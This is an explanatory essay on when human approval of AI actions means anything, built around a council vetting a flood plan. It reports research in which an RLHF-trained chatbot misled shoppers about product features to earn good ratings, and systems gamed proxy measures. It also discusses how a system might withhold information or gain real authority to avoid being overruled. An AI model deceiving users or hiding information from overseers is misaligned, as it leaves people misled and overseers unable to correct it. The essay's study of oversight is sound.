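Developers can't solve this problem by making the system doubt itself as much as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system with exaggerated doubts defers more but is less useful. They also show that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, which is very large for a thirty-year flood plan.

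### When the system knows something the approver doesn't

Unlike the person in the off-switch game, a councillor looking at step 212 does not know what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a version of the game in which the person and the system each see only part of the situation. They find that the system can then serve a perfectly rational person better by sometimes acting without asking.

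In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI system knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
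| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the system always asks, a person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and should refuse. A person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and should agree. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The person and the system do better if the system runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person's answers stay the same, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

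The legacy code can do little damage, so the system can safely run it without asking. A person who is asked then also learns that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove a rule for the extreme cases, where one side has all the relevant information the other has. That side can make the decision alone, even if neither has complete information. An approver with all the system's information can therefore safely have the last word. If the approver has only part of that information, they can't improve on the decisions of a system that shares their aims.

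Between the extremes, giving the person more information can lead the system to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best policy is to ask every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. The average worth rises from 1 to 4/3, though a designer who judged oversight by the number of questions would think it had got worse.

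If the system can tell the person everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to them. But if it can choose from only a few messages, giving it one more can reduce how often it should ask. The councillors' case is of the second kind, because they would understand very few of the simulated water levels even if the system sent them all.

A more worrying result is that giving the approver more information can make the joint outcome worse if they ignore what the system's question implies. A helpful system could then have a reason to keep the approver less informed.

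None of this justifies letting a flood-planning system skip the vote. Garber and colleagues assume that the system and the person have the same payoffs, whereas a council asks for approval partly because it can't be sure of that. They also assume a single decision, no penalty for asking and a rational person. They point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about, so even the policy with the highest payoff may be undesirable.

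### Making a question count as a warning

A question helps only if the person responds to it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI system that chooses between "play" and "ask" and a person who chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The person's judgement affects the action only when the system asks and the person oversees. By design, the person cannot override the system when it plays, so safety depends on the system's willingness to ask.

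*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. If the shelf is sound, the move is worth +430 on average to the floor operator. If a bracket is giving way, the stack will probably topple into the aisle, and the move is worth −840 on average. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate, the move is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets it go ahead.

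This time the robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket. Asking carries a penalty of 100 for the time and trouble. If the operator treats the question as routine, she will look at her +49 and say yes, so the robot would incur the penalty for nothing. It doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down, even though each side has followed a sensible rule given what the other will do.

If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it as soon as it asked. She wouldn't need to know what a bracket is, and her original 30% estimate wouldn't matter, because she could infer from the question that the hazard was real. The robot still has to judge whether she minds toppled stacks, but a 12% chance that she does is enough to justify asking.

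Without such an understanding, the operator would stop the robot only if she already thought a hazard more than 34% likely. Tong therefore recommends making questions either credible or scarce, but many current approval prompts are neither. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after clicking through 50 others, as one would expect if people learn that a prompt means nothing in particular.

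People can also learn from results. In the warehouse, nine in ten fast grabs from a failing shelf end in a spill or a collapse, and neither happens with a sound shelf, so the operator won't need many accidents to become suspicious. Alternatively, the robot can ask every time it detects a hazard. The first question achieves nothing, so this method relies on the operator responding to the next one. Both methods need repeated decisions, so neither would help the council, which has only one low bank to demolish.

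Tong's model also assumes that the robot and the operator have the same goal. A system that gained from approval would have no incentive to send the warning.

### Deciding when to interrupt

If questions should be scarce, somebody has to choose which ones to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as a problem of the value of information, which means deciding whether being less uncertain before acting justifies an interruption and a delay. That depends on timing, since a question about the buyout is worth much more before the demolitions begin than after they are finished.

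An agent can often find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one requirement for its task and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed, then ask. In one example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less. It asks after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

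This works for facts the system can find, such as the width of a culvert. The system can't learn by searching how much the council values the old neighbourhood, so it may as well ask that at the start.

People can also approve rules instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of actions that the rules allow a "delegation envelope". The system acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and stops or escalates outside it. When it is uncertain whether an action falls inside, the system acts only if the probability that it does is above a threshold, which rises with the harm the action could do. The threshold might be 80% for moving a pump inspection to another week and 99.9% for cancelling an insurance policy. Yan's experiment showed that rules made in advance aren't automatically safer.

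### Keeping the right to refuse but losing the decision

Nothing happens to the low bank without the council's vote, but the council may still lack real authority over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss has both if she knows enough to choose. If she doesn't, she keeps the right to refuse, but her subordinate in effect makes the choice.

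In their model, a subordinate studies several projects and recommends the one he likes best. The boss tries to study them too, and picks her own favourite if she succeeds. If she fails, she accepts his recommendation, because some of the other projects are terrible and she can't tell which.

Suppose the best flood plan is worth 100 to the town, and the plan the system proposes is worth 60 on average. If the council has a 10% chance of learning enough to choose for itself, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. The system's plan goes ahead 90% of the time, even though the council could have refused it every time. Raising the council's chance to 50% would raise the expected value to 80.

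Approving without understanding is rational here, and would be irrational only if the system's top-ranked plan had negative value on average. So councillors who go along with their AI system aren't necessarily lazy, and telling them to take more care may not change much.

Aghion and Tirole find that bosses lose real authority when they are overloaded or when the decision is urgent. Both conditions apply to a council that has a fortnight to read 600 steps. They also find that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's may prefer to withhold information, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI and warns that a system which chooses the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign everything off.

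In the theory, the main benefit of handing over authority is that subordinates work harder when they expect to get their way. This benefit is a weaker reason to hand authority to an AI system, which will presumably search for good plans even if the council might overrule it.

An approver who doesn't understand a plan can still benefit from having a veto. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who knows that one of three serious projects would be harmful, but not which. If the subordinate can prove his claims, she can refuse every proposal until he shows her that his isn't the harmful one. Likewise, the council could announce that it will reject any plan without measurements showing that the next village stays dry. The councillors can insist on this without understanding the pumps, but only if it has occurred to them that the next village might flood.

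### Insisting on a plan people can follow

A council that can't judge the 600-step plan can ask for a simpler one, which might run the pumps on a fixed timetable and insure the town for its actual damage instead of basing payouts on the river gauge. The town would probably pay more for insurance and pump more water than it had to.

We can use the earlier numbers to work out how much value the town could give up in exchange for a simpler plan. If the councillors could judge the simpler plan perfectly, and it was just as likely to be harmful, it would need to be worth 7.2 when it works to match the 6.5 that the approver with the better screen achieves with the 10-point plan, or 6.1 to match the other approver. Nobody judges perfectly, so the town can give up less than this. It could have nothing to give up if the simple plan is simple because it ignores something, such as how the river behaves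 when the ground is already wet.

The council can also refuse outright. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 50, going ahead is worse than doing nothing if the chance of harm is above one in six. When the approver sees the short description, a yes brings the risk below that level only if fewer than 25% of such plans are harmful. With the better screen, the limit is about 41%. Above these limits, approval is still evidence in the plan's favour, but it is too weak to justify going ahead.

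But the river floods, so doing nothing may be worth less than zero. If refusing the plan would leave the town 5 points worse off, the town should accept a risk of up to one in four instead of one in six. Rejecting every plan the town can't follow would look cautious but could lead to a flood.

### Going ahead in stages

Councillors who can't predict a plan's effects may still recognise them when they appear. This is a reason to carry out a small or reversible part first, in addition to keeping options open. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, deletion to a recycle bin and staged execution where the task allows, and ask for confirmation before an irreversible step.

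Whether a trial is worthwhile depends mainly on how much of the harm it reveals. Take the plan worth +10 or −50 again, and suppose that a trial costs 1 point. If the plan is harmful, the trial exposes this 80% of the time, after only 5 points of damage, and the town stops. The average worth is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0.8 × −5 + 0.2 × −50) − 1 = 6.6

That is slightly better than asking the approver with the better screen, and it doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm. If the trial exposes the harm only 20% of the time, the average drops to 3.9, slightly worse than going ahead without a trial.

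Asking for approval in stages can save time, because an early mistake is easier to correct before the agent has built more steps on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people who supervised agents through long tasks. Confirming the agent's work along the way cut the time to finish by 13.54%, and 81% of the participants preferred it.

In the flood plan, the council could buy the houses on the low bank but leave them standing until the new pump rules have been in use for a wet winter. If water reaches the next village, the town can restore the old rules and sell the houses back. Waiting would delay the plan by a year, and the town would have to pay for the houses' upkeep. The reversal would also be incomplete, because a family that has moved its children to another school may not want to return.

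Trying one part of a plan alone can be misleading. Testing the pump rules while people still live on the low bank would flood them and reveal little about the finished plan.

The right to stop later is also worth less than it seems, because stopping causes a loss of its own. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate starts work without permission and the boss can halt it afterwards, but only at a loss. She will halt the work only if doing so avoids a larger loss than it causes. If abandoning the buyout halfway would lose the town 30 points, the council should carry on even after discovering that the wall plan would have been 20 points better.

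### Asking again once the results are visible

People could give their verdict after a plan has taken effect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested training a system on such verdicts. Their shopping chatbot could see every product's features, while customers could learn about them only by asking. When the chatbot was trained with ordinary RLHF, which uses ratings that customers give at the end of the conversation, those ratings rose while the customers' real outcomes got steadily worse. A chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

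In the alternative, hindsight simulation, a customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, a second model simulates what happens next, and the customer rates the service only after seeing the result. During training, an AI model also played the customers. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 real people to shop with the two chatbots. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the person's requirement, and up to 1 if it did, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

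| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Yet people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, and the difference became obvious to them only once they saw the results. Their earlier approval was therefore nearly useless for telling a harmful adviser from a helpful one.

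The simulated results don't have to be perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that even when the simulation is wrong, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, because the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer.

This seems to contradict the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, in which letting results influence approval brought the cheating back. The two cases differ in which results people saw. In the loan task, the score was wrong because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. In the shop, the customer learned whether the screen had the resolution they needed, which was what they cared about. Later feedback is an improvement when people can see the result that matters, but if they see only a stand-in for it, such as a dry town centre, a system can learn to produce the stand-in.

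Asking again can take little effort. Yan ended each simulated day with a list of the actions that had gone ahead, and people marked each one as fine, not what they wanted or not sure. For a flood plan, though, the council would have to wait years for real results or trust a simulation of the river, the insurance market and the townspeople. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

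Asking people after they have lived with a plan still misses some harms. If the new pump rule slowly floods cellars in the next village and nobody there connects this with the pumps, the councillors will still see a dry town after ten years and approve of the plan again. Similarly, a shop customer misled about 8K support would still leave a good rating if they never watched anything in 8K. Training on such verdicts would make the problem worse, because it would favour plans whose harm stays hidden or begins after the last survey.

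Other harms are easy to see but permanent. Once the houses are gone, residents can vote that they regret the plan, which can stop the next town from making the same mistake but can't bring the neighbourhood back. A decision like that has to rely entirely on the earlier approval, however weak it is as evidence.

### What a weak approval still provides

If the person asked approves everything, the plan in the example is still worth 4, the same as if nobody had asked. That figure includes only the plan's effects on the town. It doesn't include the consent of the 200 households, which matters even if their answers predict nothing about flooding. A family that refuses because the grandmother was born in the house is withholding permission, not making a mistake about the pumps. The council can't consent for the family, though its vote may give the town legal power to proceed without the family's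 consent.

An approval step also delays the plan and makes it public, which can be useful even if the approvers' judgement adds nothing. For example, somebody in the next village might read the plan during the fortnight before the vote and remember that the county replaced the culvert, which the planners had missed.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that a person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and people may hold the approver responsible for something the approver couldn't control.

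Aghion and Tirole describe a similar concern in the law on companies that harm outsiders. Some legal specialists think directors and parent companies should be more liable when they oversee only a few activities, since they then had a realistic chance of knowing what was going on. By that standard, a councillor who had a fortnight to review 600 steps deserves less of the blame than whoever set the deadline. The minutes could record who set the deadline, who wrote the summary, and which checks the council requested but didn't get.
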